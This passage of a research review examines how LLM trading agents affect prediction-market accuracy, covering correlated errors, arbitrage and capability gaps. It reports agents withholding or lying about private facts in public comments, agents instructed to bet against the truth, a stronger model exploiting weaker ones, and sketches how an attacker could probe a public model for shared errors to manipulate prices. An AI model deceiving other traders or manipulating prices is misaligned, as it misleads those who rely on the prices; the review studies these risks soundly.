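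This matters for correcting prices, because an insider and a manipulator can move a price in the same way. Galanis did not test that case, but agents that revert to their own estimates when the inference gets difficult would remove an insider's information from the price as readily as a manipulator's distortion.

The agents also did not earn the profits that should attract traders who correct prices. In the first wave they lost £46 each on average, whereas they would have earned about £25 each from the market maker's subsidy if the markets had reached the right answer. Stronger agents did better at their rivals' expense. The summary of earlier results in the second wave improved neither accuracy nor profits. Galanis tested only models available by April 2026.

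### Starting prices and messages

Galanis started the markets at prices of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. A misleading starting price resembles a price that someone manipulated before the agents arrived. On average, it made no detectable difference to the final price, but according to his power calculations, the experiment could not reliably have detected an effect on the mean error.

In the Very Hard version, the starting price affected the worst cases but not the median market. The correct answer is no, so 0.3 was the most accurate starting price, yet the worst cases unexpectedly had larger errors when markets began there.

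A starting price only partly simulates manipulation. It exists before anyone trades, so agents have no reason to think an informed buyer produced it. A manipulator who buys midway through trading could be mistaken for an informed buyer, and can buy again after the agents sell.

In half the markets, agents could also post public comments. Comments did not affect accuracy, and for this comparison the experiment was large enough to have detected a moderate effect. Every agent also wrote a private justification for each trade, which it could read in later calls. In the markets with comments, the justifications averaged 83.5 words and the comments 40. Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment revealed the agent's private fact, withheld it or lied about it. Withholding and lying became more common in the harder versions, and more common still in the second wave, where agents had read,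 among other lessons, that comments made no difference to accuracy.

The agents were cagey but didn't follow a consistent plan. A trader with no more trades to make loses nothing by revealing what it knows, so one that planned ahead might conceal its information until its last turn and then share it. In six-round markets, trader 1 has its last turn in round 4 and trader 2 in round 5, but neither became reliably more open then. Honesty rose instead in rounds 3, 6 and 9. A market could end in any of these rounds, but honesty rose in round 6 even in nine-round markets, where the agent speaking would trade again. Trader 3 always acts in these rounds, so Galanis can't tell whether the agents were reacting to the round number or to something about trader 3's position. Telling agents to maximise their profit over all rounds hardly changed their messages.

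### Bargaining over a price

Galanis's agents could always trade with the market maker. On an order book, they would have had to agree on a price with another trader. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this. They repeated a classic experiment that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. It uses a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post offers and trade when two offers meet.

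Eleven buyers each had a maximum price and eleven sellers each had a minimum, spread between $0.75 and $3.25, and no trader knew anyone else's limit. If the market worked perfectly, six units would sell at about $2.00. Smith's human traders got close to this within five rounds. The typical gap between their prices and $2.00 (measured like a standard deviation) fell from 11.8 per cent to 3.5 per cent.

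Struski and colleagues ran ten markets with each of three models, and none fully converged. Markets of GPT-5.4 mini came closest, with the gap falling from 27.6 to 11.7 per cent and traders realising 91 per cent of the possible gains by the fifth round. The larger GPT-5.4 did worse. Its agents improved their offers a cent at a time and often failed to trade, so they completed only 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round and in one round realised 36 per cent of the possible gains. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no steady improvement either.

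Struski and colleagues warn that they did not design the study to measure the effect of model size. Still, the results show a weakness that would not be visible under an LMSR. An agent may correctly estimate that a contract priced at 0.80 is worth 0.50 but leave the price uncorrected while it waits for a slightly better one.

Language models sometimes price assets more accurately than people do. Galanis cites an experiment by Henning and colleagues (2025) in which language models priced an asset near its fundamental value, in a setting where human traders regularly produce bubbles.

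### Removing inconsistent prices

Software already corrects one kind of pricing error quickly. If a "yes" contract costs 55 cents and the matching "no" contract costs 40 cents, a trader can buy both for 95 cents and be guaranteed a $1 payout. This arbitrage pushes the combined price back towards $1.

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimated that traders made about $40 million from arbitrage on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025. About $10.6 million came from mismatched "yes" and "no" prices on a single outcome, and $29 million from questions with several possible winners, where the prices of all the outcomes should add up to $1. Logical links between separate markets on the 2024 US election yielded only about $95,000. The most successful account made $2 million over 4,049 transactions, and some of the biggest accounts traded so often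 that they were probably bots. There is no evidence that these were LLM agents, and a simple program can check whether prices add up.

The $40 million estimate is generous because Saguillo and colleagues grouped an account's trades into one arbitrage if they fell within about an hour of each other, and included positions that left out unlikely outcomes, so the profit was not certain. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, applied much stricter rules and found $291,424 for the same year. They counted only complete sets of contracts bought within ten minutes, or positions that a trader assembled within about ten seconds of converting them through Polymarket's own software. They also excluded single-outcome mismatches, because "yes" and "no" on Polymarket are two views of the same order book and the apparent gaps they examined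 were data errors. The two figures measure different things, so both could be correct, but nearly riskless profit was probably far below $40 million.

*Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The study used order-book snapshots and, according to Gebele and colleagues, found only a small number of single-market arbitrage opportunities that a trader could have executed.

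Gebele and colleagues also show that price accuracy depends heavily on the exchange's rules. Take an election with candidates A, B and C. "No" on A plus "no" on B pays $1 if either of them wins and $2 if C wins, the same as a dollar in cash plus "yes" on C. Polymarket lets traders swap the first bundle for the second immediately, but not the reverse, so a trader who spots an error in the other direction may have to hold the contracts until settlement. In order books from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes of mispricing in the direction without a swap and 36 in the direction with one. The median profit from a swap fell from about $1 in the period to July 2024 to about 8 cents by early 2026, which suggests that more traders, or faster ones, were competing for it.

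Arbitrageurs don't need an opinion about the outcome. They make prices consistent with each other, but consistent prices can all be wrong. If a manipulator pushes "finishes by Friday" to $0.80 in an LMSR, the opposite contract automatically falls to $0.20. The two prices still add up to $1, so there is no arbitrage opportunity.

Arbitrage can even spread a distortion. Suppose two exchanges with equally deep LMSR markets list the migration contract at 0.50, the correct price, and a manipulator pushes one of them to 0.80. An arbitrageur who knows nothing about the migration buys "yes" on the unmanipulated exchange and "no" on the manipulated one until the prices meet at about 0.67. It spends $58.78 and collects $69.31 whatever happens, for a profit of $10.54. The error on the manipulated exchange shrinks from 30 points to 17, but the previously accurate exchange is now also wrong by 17 points.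 Only a trader with an independent estimate of the migration's chances has a reason to move both prices back to 0.50.

### Supplying new information

Providing such estimates is a forecasting task, and trading records are only indirect evidence of whether AI agents can do it. Galanis cites some encouraging results. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2025) found that ChatGPT 4 could predict how stocks would react to news headlines, and that performance improved with model size. Sheng and colleagues (2026) found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 2 to 4 per cent a year higher than those of other funds. But people still run those funds, and better-managed funds may have been quicker to adopt the technology.

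There is little evidence from prediction markets themselves. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed historical order books from four events on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, and gave each trading program $1,000 per event. An agent based on the small model gpt-4.1-nano lost 2.77 per cent overall. A program that traded at random lost 0.13 per cent, mainly because it traded so little. A simple rule gained 1.67 per cent by buying when a price fell well below its recent average and selling when it rose well above it, but nearly all of the gain came from one volatile Bitcoin market. The model's regular briefing covered its holdings, the quotes and the time left, but no news about the events, so the benchmark barely tested forecasting. With only four events and one small model, it is also weak evidence of what frontier models could do.

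The largest record of agents trading real money comes from cryptocurrency markets. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that Barton and colleagues' own laboratory built and ran. In the first, users funded 3,505 accounts, and copies of one Qwen model traded them for 21 days in February and March 2026. Only 16.2 per cent of the accounts ended in profit, but a fee of 2.3 per cent on every swap made profits difficult to achieve. The second system had between 500 and 600 agents over its lifetime, most of them trading simulated money at live prices from June to August. They made money on 41 per cent of completed trades, compared with 50 per cent for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. That sample came from a leaderboard, so it may overstate how well ordinary traders perform.

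Barton and colleagues also gave three frontier models the same 416 recorded trading situations and measured how far each model's choices fell short of the best available trade. The average shortfalls were 2.63 to 2.64 per cent, with no significant difference between the models, although the full test cost $8.25 to run with one model and $203.61 with another. Over a horizon of hours, in markets where short-term prices may be close to unpredictable, paying for a more capable model brought no measurable improvement. The result could be different in a prediction market on a question that rewards research.

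The agents' choice of trades is more worrying for price correction. The system showed them a short list of the coins with the biggest gains, the biggest losses and the highest trading volume. The agents opened 46.5 per cent of their new positions in coins on the list, compared with the 8.9 per cent expected if they had chosen at random. They also bought the third-biggest gainer, the last one shown, far more than the fourth. They opened positions after sharp one-hour moves about two and a half times as often as chance would predict, with no sign that these trades paid off. Someone who pushed a coin's price up far enough to get it onto the list might well have led AI agents to buy the coin instead of correcting its price.

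Barton and colleagues could not measure whether the agents made prices more accurate, because a cryptocurrency has no settlement that reveals its true value. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating a market in which LLM agents trade contracts whose true probability is known. Maresca varied only when the contracts would settle and whether the exchange paid interest on positions. The agents put 74.9 per cent of their wealth into the market when settlement was four days away, but 16.9 per cent when it was two years away, because they could earn more elsewhere. Paying interest raised the two-year figure to 61.6 per cent.

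The longer wait alone biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, so the few agents who still traded kept prices nearly accurate. But Maresca's simulation included no traders who were trying to distort prices. A manipulator would have faced less than a quarter as much money from other traders in the two-year market without interest as in the four-day market, however well those traders could forecast.

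## What happens when the traders share the same errors

Adding traders improves a price when their mistakes differ, because one trader's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. Copies of one language model tend to overestimate together. Suppose ten copies estimate the chance that the migration finishes by Friday, and each is typically off by 20 points. The average of the ten estimates would typically be off by about 6 points if their errors were independent, but by about 17 if each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.70.

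### Counting independent forecasters

Let N forecasters have errors of equal variance σ², with a correlation of ρ between each pair. The variance of their average error is σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N, whereas for N independent forecasters it would be σ²/N. The effective number of forecasters is the number of independent ones whose average would be equally accurate:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For ten agents at ρ = 0.70 this gives 10/7.3, or about 1.4. As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

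| Correlation between errors | 10 agents | 40 agents | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Agents can share errors without communicating. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined models' rough estimates of unknown quantities. Within a single run, a model's separate attempts at each question had an average error in common, which further attempts can't average away. After subtracting that average, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated.

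### A market of identical agents

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran LMSR markets among copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to elicit common misconceptions, and each market had one correct answer and one wrong one. Agents traded in random order for three rounds, with the liquidity parameter b set to 100, and saw the current price before each trade. Each started with $100 and carried its gains and losses through 50 questions. An agent bet only if its stated confidence exceeded the price of its chosen answer, and the size of that gap determined what share of its wealth it staked.

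The honest agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents favoured the right answer 67.6, 68.0, 66.0 and 69.6 per cent of the time, while one agent answering alone was right 70.2 per cent of the time. A majority vote of nine agents with that accuracy but independent errors would be right about 90 per cent of the time.

Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimization, a late stage of training that teaches a model to favour the kind of response evaluators prefer. They compared versions of the same model before and after one such method, direct preference optimization (DPO). In Tulu 3, an open model family from the research institute AllenAI, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter one. A pair of models from Princeton showed a larger jump, from 0.18 to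 0.64, but the earlier version was right only 54.3 per cent of the time, and near-random guesses correlate little.

The correlation between copies partly measures how consistently a model repeats itself. A model that always gave the same answer would have a correlation of 1 however accurate it was. Making the agents' sampling more random reduced the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy, though ten agents still counted as only 1.7 independent agents. DPO raised the accuracy of the larger Tulu model from 67.9 to 78.1 per cent, which may well outweigh the loss of variety in its answers.

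The evidence on market accuracy is weaker than the evidence on correlation. In the main comparison, the ten-agent market scored 67.6 per cent with a margin of error of 5.2 points, so its interval overlaps the single agent's. Another set of ten-agent markets scored 70.4 per cent. Adding copies of the agent did not visibly improve accuracy, but the data don't show that the market did worse than one agent.

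The trading rule, which is a heuristic, may partly explain the poor prices. The agents usually claimed 90 to 100 per cent confidence, and an agent with $100 and 95 per cent confidence would stake $60 on an answer priced at 0.35, raising the price to 0.64. With swings that large, the final price depends heavily on who trades last, so even agents with independent errors might have produced poor prices.

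TruthfulQA probably inflates the correlation too, as Begin and colleagues acknowledge. It can't easily explain the rise after DPO, though, because they used the same questions before and after. A more basic limit is that no agent had private information. If copies of one model each hold different facts about the migration, they can still contribute those facts to the price, and the figure of 1.4 does not apply to them.

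### Hostile traders in the market

Begin and colleagues also told some agents to identify the right answer and bet against it. They compared the market with a debate, in which agents read each other's answers and reasoning before answering again. The table gives the percentage of questions each method got right, with margins of error.

| Honest and hostile agents | Market | Debate |
|---|---|---|
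| 9 and 1 | 67.6 ± 5.2 | 74.0 ± 2.3 |
| 5 and 5 | 59.2 ± 6.7 | 67.3 ± 4.7 |
| 2 and 8 | 58.8 ± 2.7 | 50.0 ± 11.3 |
| 1 and 9 | 59.6 ± 5.7 | 44.0 ± 4.5 |

Debate did better than the market when most agents were honest, but the market did better when only one in ten was. Hostile traders lose money on bad bets, while debaters face no penalty for misleading arguments. With one in ten agents honest, the market was still only 59.6 per cent accurate, which is not far above chance.

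The hostile agents also didn't follow their instruction reliably. The correlation between hostile and honest errors was −0.33, but it would have been about −0.70 if each hostile agent had reliably bet against the answer an honest copy would choose. A more capable model would probably follow the instruction more reliably, which might make the market less robust.

In another test, hostile agents skipped a trade whenever the right answer's price was above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.65, accuracy rose from 58.4 to 75.2 per cent when nine in ten agents were hostile, and from 55.2 to 77.2 per cent when eight in ten were. Begin and colleagues call this self-deterrence and argue that overturning a high price takes too much capital.

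However, the experimenters' program skipped the trades; the hostile agents didn't choose to abstain. The program used the answer key to identify which price to check. The hostile agents missed about 45 per cent of their trades, all when the market was leaning towards the truth. With a threshold of 0.40, below the opening price, they missed 87 per cent and accuracy was much the same. They also had enough capital to trade, since each started with $100 and pulling the right answer down from 0.65 to 0.50 costs $26.24 under this LMSR. An attacker who gains from a false price has most reason to trade when the market is leaning towards the truth, which is when this rule stops it from trading.

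### Whether capable models make more similar errors

Preference optimization makes copies of a model more alike. For a public exchange, where traders can choose among many models, it matters more whether different models also become more alike as they improve. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on a leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after the researchers controlled for whether they shared a developer. A larger set of 349 models showed the same pattern.

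*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' errors became more similar with capability, even on a measure that corrects for accuracy. One possible explanation is that better models err mainly on hard questions with one especially plausible wrong answer, but question difficulty explained little of the trend.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found something similar in trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and value. The rest of their trading was more similar among more capable models, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. The analysis treats 21 pairs of models as separate observations although they come from only seven models, so the statistical evidence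 is weaker than it looks.

There are exceptions. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on commonsense reasoning. Weaker open-weight models had the most similar failures, and Claude Opus 4.7's failures were the least like those of the other models.

Prices can still improve as models become more capable, because capable models are wrong less often. Suppose two weak models are each wrong on 30 per cent of questions and share half of those errors, while two strong models are each wrong on 10 per cent and share 80 per cent of those errors. The weak pair shares a wrong answer on 15 per cent of questions and the strong pair on 8 per cent. The strong pair would produce better prices overall, but when one of them was wrong, the other would be less likely to correct it.

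The evidence from forecasting is less clear. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula, three such models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. But Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, so every forecaster's error includes whatever was unpredictable about the event. Two forecasters who gave a 50 per cent chance of heads on each of a series of fair coin tosses would have perfectly correlated errors, though neither had made a mistake.

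### What common errors offer a manipulator

Suppose the migration has a 50 per cent chance of finishing on time, but every copy of a popular model puts it at 80 per cent. A manipulator would normally expect to lose $22.31 by pushing the price to 0.80. Here the copies push it there with their own money, and if someone sells the price down, they buy it back up. Copies with the same mistaken belief act like a single whale in the formula from Smart and colleagues. If they hold 80 per cent of the capital and are wrong by 30 points, the price is wrong by 24 points.

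An attacker can look for shared errors in advance. If the model is publicly available, the attacker can run a copy on thousands of questions, or on many wordings of a false report, and keep the ones that lead the model to a wrong answer. The hostile agents in Begin and colleagues' experiment followed a fixed instruction and did no such search.

Ross and colleagues simulated markets in which LLMs traded an asset alongside traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, more LLM traders brought the price closer to the asset's true value. The researchers then gave every agent the same commentary, which falsely claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. In markets with only LLM traders, the pricing error reached five to seven times that of a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest benchmark scores of the three models tested, traded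 in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 54 and 68 per cent for the others. The test was severe because the commentary explicitly told agents to use the lower value, so it measured obedience as much as judgement.

Predictable errors also attract traders who want to make a profit, not push the price to a particular level. Someone who knows that the copies are wrong can buy "no" shares, which exploits the copies and corrects the price. The manipulator is safest where nobody else has an independent estimate, or where those who do have too little money to outlast the copies. The simulation didn't include traders who exploit the copies' errors for profit.

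### Mixed models and disclosure

The obvious defence is to mix models. Begin and colleagues tested four small model families and found an average correlation of 0.40 between agents from different families, compared with 0.68 within a family. They estimate that ten agents would then be worth about 2.2 independent forecasters, which assumes that no two agents share a model. In a market of five Llama and five Qwen agents, 20 of the 45 pairs still do, and the study's averages imply about 1.9 independent forecasters. Giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, achieved about as much, lowering the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy.

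Mixing stronger forecasters may help too. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best team of five forecasts from five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best team used four of the models. Scores were on a scale where a constant 50 per cent forecast gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100. Dropping Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, even though it was only the third most accurate model alone. Dropping GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other. But Aitchison and colleagues chose the team on the same questions they used to score it and gave no confidence intervals.

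Variety can also let weak models outvote a strong one. In Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, majority votes of three models on hard questions were on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three. When the models had similar accuracy, a mixed group beat repeated samples from the best model by 2.7 points. On one set of open-ended maths problems, all 67 models failed on 5.2 per cent of questions, more than twice the rate that their pairwise correlations predicted. An N_eff calculated from those correlations would understate the risk of all the models failing together.

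One advantage of a market over a vote is that it gives operators some reason to seek out unusual models. Once one copy of a model has moved the price to its own estimate, a second copy has nothing to gain, but a trader with a different and better estimate can still profit. Operators may still choose the popular model if it is more accurate on most questions. Markets with a mix of models can also behave less predictably. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that simulated asset markets stayed close to rational pricing when every agent used the same frontier model, while interactions between different models produced complex price dynamics.

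Begin and colleagues suggest that exchanges monitor N_eff and consider requiring traders to disclose their models. Knowing only a model's provider would help little in predicting shared errors, because the correlation on the hard questions in Chen's study was almost the same within model families (0.40) as between them (0.38). Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose comparing outputs instead. They compressed the raw answers of 38 models together to measure how much structure the answers shared. Pairs of models whose answers shared less structure tended to make fewer of the same mistakes on ten separate benchmarks, though the association was modest.

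Public disclosure would also let an attacker learn which model to practice against. An exchange could avoid this by collecting the information confidentially, or by testing agents itself on questions whose answers it already knows. It would need to test them before they see a price, since agents that copy the market will appear to share errors even if they use different models.

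## When one agent is far more capable than the rest

If copies of a popular model have pushed a price in the wrong direction, a much more capable trader can profit by correcting it. But a large gap in capability affects a market differently from a general rise in capability. If every agent in the migration market gets better at reading test results, the price becomes more accurate and nobody gains an edge, but if only one improves, the others have to trade against an agent that reads the results better than they do.

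In the first wave of Galanis's experiment, an agent earned about £14 more for each point of its own capability score and £11 less for each point of its group's average score. By those estimates, adding 10 points to all three agents would raise each one's profit by about £31. Adding 10 points to only one agent would raise its profit by £104 and lower each of the others' profits by £37.

### What a better-informed trader costs everyone else

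Anyone who offers to trade with everyone will lose money to those who know more, a problem economists call adverse selection. The standard model comes from Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom (1985). *Information thermodynamics of financial markets* (Touzo, Marsili and Zagier, 2020) presents a simple version, in which a contract is equally likely to be worth $1 or nothing. A share m of traders know which, and the rest buy or sell at random. A market maker can't tell the two groups apart, and competition forces it to quote prices at which it breaks even.

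Suppose m is 0.1 and 100 traders arrive. If the contract is worth $1, the 10 informed traders buy, as do about 45 of the others. If it is worth nothing, only the 45 buy. A buy order therefore implies a 55 per cent chance that the contract is worth $1, so the market maker must charge 55 cents. The same reasoning for any m gives

ask = (1 + m)/2, bid = (1 − m)/2, spread = m.

| Informed share m | Bid | Ask | Informed trader's gain per contract | Uninformed trader's average loss per contract |
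|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.45 | $0.55 | $0.45 | $0.05 |
| 0.6 | $0.20 | $0.80 | $0.20 | $0.30 |

The market maker covers its losses to informed traders by charging uninformed traders more. At 30 cents a contract, many uninformed traders would leave, which would widen the spread further. If half of the 90 uninformed traders in the first case left, m would rise from 0.10 to 0.18 and the spread would widen from 10 cents to 18.

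The price does approach the correct value faster when many traders are informed. When m is 0.6, two more purchases than sales bring the price to $0.94, compared with 14 more when m is 0.1. But the wide spread also keeps out traders with useful but incomplete information. An agent that puts the probability at 0.70 has no reason to buy at $0.80 or sell at $0.20, so the price never reflects what it knows.

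The model assumes that the market maker knows m. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008), a review of research on price formation, calls this assumption not very realistic. The assumption matters when a very capable agent arrives unannounced. If the market maker quotes prices for m = 0.1 and m is actually 0.6, it loses an average of 25 cents on the first contract it trades.

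### Why rational traders might not trade at all

If every trader were informed, the market maker would sell only at $1 and buy only at $0, and trading for profit would stop. The no-trade theorem, which Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982, extends this result to markets where each trader has only part of the information. Because one trader's gain is another's loss, each should treat the other's willingness to trade as a warning.

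The theorem assumes that traders start from the same prior beliefs, trade only for profit, and all know that the others are rational. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) explains that, under these assumptions, the price is at least as informative as any one trader's belief, so a rational trader should not bet against it. The paper adds that people trade anyway. A large capability gap gives weaker agents a more practical reason not to trade, because they need only know that whoever accepts their offers is probably better informed.

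The sponsor's subsidy in an LMSR removes this obstacle, but it may not keep weaker agents in the market. With b = 100 and a starting price of 0.50, a capable agent that moves the winning contract to 0.95 before anyone else trades collects $64.19 of the sponsor's maximum payout of $69.31. Later agents can earn at most $5.13 in total, which may not cover the cost of their research.

### How winners gain influence over the price

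Accurate traders also grow richer, and their wealth gives them more influence over later prices. Beygelzimer and colleagues analysed this for Kelly bettors, who stake the fraction of their wealth that maximises its expected growth rate. In their model, as in the formula from Smart and colleagues, the price is the wealth-weighted average of the traders' beliefs. If the event occurs, each trader's wealth is multiplied by the probability that trader gave the event, divided by the price. If it does not occur, each trader's wealth is multiplied by the probability that trader gave to "no", divided by the price of "no".

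Two agents have $100 each and believe an event has a probability of 0.7 and 0.5, respectively. The price is 0.6. The first stakes $25 on "yes" and the second stakes $16.67 on "no". If the event occurs, their wealth is multiplied by 0.7/0.6 and 0.5/0.6, or about 1.17 and 0.83, which leaves them with $116.67 and $83.33. If their beliefs stay the same, the next price will be about 0.62, closer to the winner's estimate. If the event does not occur, they end with $75 and $125.

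These changes follow Bayes' law, with each trader's share of the wealth serving as the probability that this trader is the one to believe. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that the market's total log error, over any number of questions, exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the wealth. If 100 traders start out equally rich, the difference is at most 4.6, even if the best trader is far more accurate than the rest.

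How quickly one trader takes over depends on how much more accurate it is than its rivals. If the true probability is always 0.7, an agent that knows this will typically hold about 98 per cent of the wealth after 50 markets against a rival that always says 0.5, and about 57 per cent against one that always says 0.65.

Suppose the agent with 98 per cent of the wealth now wants a false price. The true probability is 0.5, its rival says so, and it bets as if the probability were 0.9. The price goes to 0.89. The agent gains 0.9 per cent of its wealth if the event occurs and loses 7.4 per cent if it doesn't, so the distortion costs it 3.3 per cent on average. An agent with half of the wealth that did the same would move the price only to 0.70 and would lose an average of 19 per cent. Dominance makes distortion cheaper relative to the manipulator's wealth, because the rival has so little money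 left to bet against it. (This market has no subsidised market maker to take the other side.)

The rival would recover if the distortions continued. Its share of total wealth would rise from 2 per cent to about 9 per cent the first time the event failed to occur. The theorem still applies, but with w at 0.02 it allows up to 3.9 of extra log error, enough for about eight distortions of this size. An organisation that relies on the price for one important decision could be misled long before the price becomes accurate again.

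More cautious betting slows the concentration of wealth. When Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 agents that each staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth was more evenly spread after 150 markets, but prices were more volatile. Betting a fraction of the Kelly amount is equivalent to averaging one's own belief with the market price. A weak agent that defers completely to the price bets nothing, so it keeps its money but no longer checks the dominant trader.

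All of this assumes that agents ignore their own effect on the price, but a dominant trader would have good reason to take it into account. It also assumes a closed market. On a public exchange, outsiders can add money when a price looks wrong, and winners can withdraw their own money.

### Experiments with unequal agents

A capable agent may profit more from anticipating other traders' mistakes than from correcting them. *Machine Spirits*, by Saxena and colleagues, describes a simulated market in an asset worth 60. Six agents forecast the asset's price for 50 periods. Higher forecasts pushed the price up, and agents earned more for accurate forecasts. When all six agents ran on Qwen3-14B, a small open model, bubbles always formed. The researchers then replaced one of the six with a more advanced model.

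Gemini 3 Flash began by forecasting 60, then modelled what the Qwen agents would do and followed the trend. It earned an average of 535.5 per period, compared with 387.9 for the Qwen agents. Bubbles were sharper than in all-Qwen markets, typically losing half their height 5.9 periods after the peak instead of 8.6. GPT-5 Mini also switched to following the trend, but more cautiously. It slowed the build-up of bubbles and earned 320.1, compared with 405.8 for the Qwen agents in its markets.

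Saxena and colleagues conclude that Gemini exploited the weaker agents, but the way the agents were paid makes this hard to establish. Each agent earned money for its own accuracy, so Gemini's earnings were not taken from the others, and the Qwen agents earned only about 4 per cent less alongside Gemini than alongside GPT-5 Mini. Gemini also seems to have recognised the experiment from its training data, since it sometimes referred to a pricing equation that was not in its instructions. Gemini would have achieved little by forecasting the correct price of 60 while the others forecast much higher prices. If the five other agents all forecast the maximum of 1,000, a sixth that forecast 60 would reduce the price only from 955 to 806 and earn nothing.

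In any given deal, a better price for one side is a worse price for the other. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had language models haggle over real products, with the buyer given a budget and the seller an estimated wholesale cost. Weaker sellers facing DeepSeek-R1 received 7 to 14 per cent less, and weaker buyers paid 1 to 2 per cent more, than when DeepSeek-R1 played both sides. The comparison covers 39 cases with an average price of about $1.4 million, so property sales probably dominate the percentages. The weaker models, GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models, were already old in 2025 and made plain errors, such as selling below cost. A strong opponent doesn't need much skill to benefit from such errors.

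Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested a smaller gap with real goods. Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees in four parallel markets. In two of these, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Opus may also have picked better opportunities, which would inflate these estimates.

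The employees hardly noticed the difference, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale where the midpoint, 4, meant fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. In a prediction market, losses at settlement would make a weak agent's performance easier to see, though its owner could still mistake a lack of skill for bad luck.

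A more capable model does not always get the better deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest tier accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of cases, and the flagship models never did. But the division of the gains depended heavily on the provider. When selling to other providers' flagships, Alibaba's flagship Qwen model kept 27 per cent of the gains, while Google's flagship kept 48 per cent. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) suggests one reason why skill may not lead to better terms. The agents it tested often worked out early what the other side wanted, but did not consistently use this to get more in return for their concessions.

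These negotiations also lack the competition that protects weaker traders in an open market. When two agents bargain alone, nobody else can make the weaker one a better offer. On an exchange, a second capable agent could compete for the same profit, and the weaker agent would get a better price without becoming more skilled.

### Specialist or unchecked trader

Dominance may mean that the best forecaster does most of the forecasting. One well-funded trader who is right is enough to make the price accurate, and the others can save their effort for questions they understand better. Galanis cites Bossaerts and colleagues' 2024 study of LMSR markets with human traders. Informed traders were a small minority, only they earned the profits that informed trading should bring, and markets that included them made better forecasts. In Galanis's own experiment, groups whose members varied more in capability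 had smaller errors in their least accurate markets.

But a capable agent doesn't know everything. In the migration market, it may interpret network tests better than any other agent but know nothing about the staff rota. If it has taken most of the rota agent's money, or the rota agent has stopped trading because it usually loses, that agent's news of an extra crew may barely move the price. Wealth earned on one kind of question also gives a trader influence over other questions where it has no special skill. And if the dominant agent makes a mistake, or acquires a stake in the decision, the agents that could have corrected the price may have too little money to do so.

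We can't tell from accurate prices which account is right, because both predict accuracy as long as the dominant agent is honest and well informed. The existing experiments don't resolve the question either. Galanis gave every agent £1,000, and in Saxena and colleagues' market an agent's earnings had no effect on its influence over the price. Begin and colleagues let wealth accumulate over 50 questions in their LMSR markets, but only among copies of the same model.

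A better experiment would let unequal agents trade through a long series of questions and keep their winnings. In randomly chosen markets, the researchers would secretly pay the richest agent to produce a false price and measure how much of the distortion the others removed. In other markets, they would give an important fact only to one of the poorest agents. If prices reflected such facts as well late in the series as at the start, the richest agent's dominance would look more like specialisation. If prices stopped reflecting them as wealth became concentrated, the market would be losing information as well as its check on the dominant trader.

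## Misleading other traders with orders and messages

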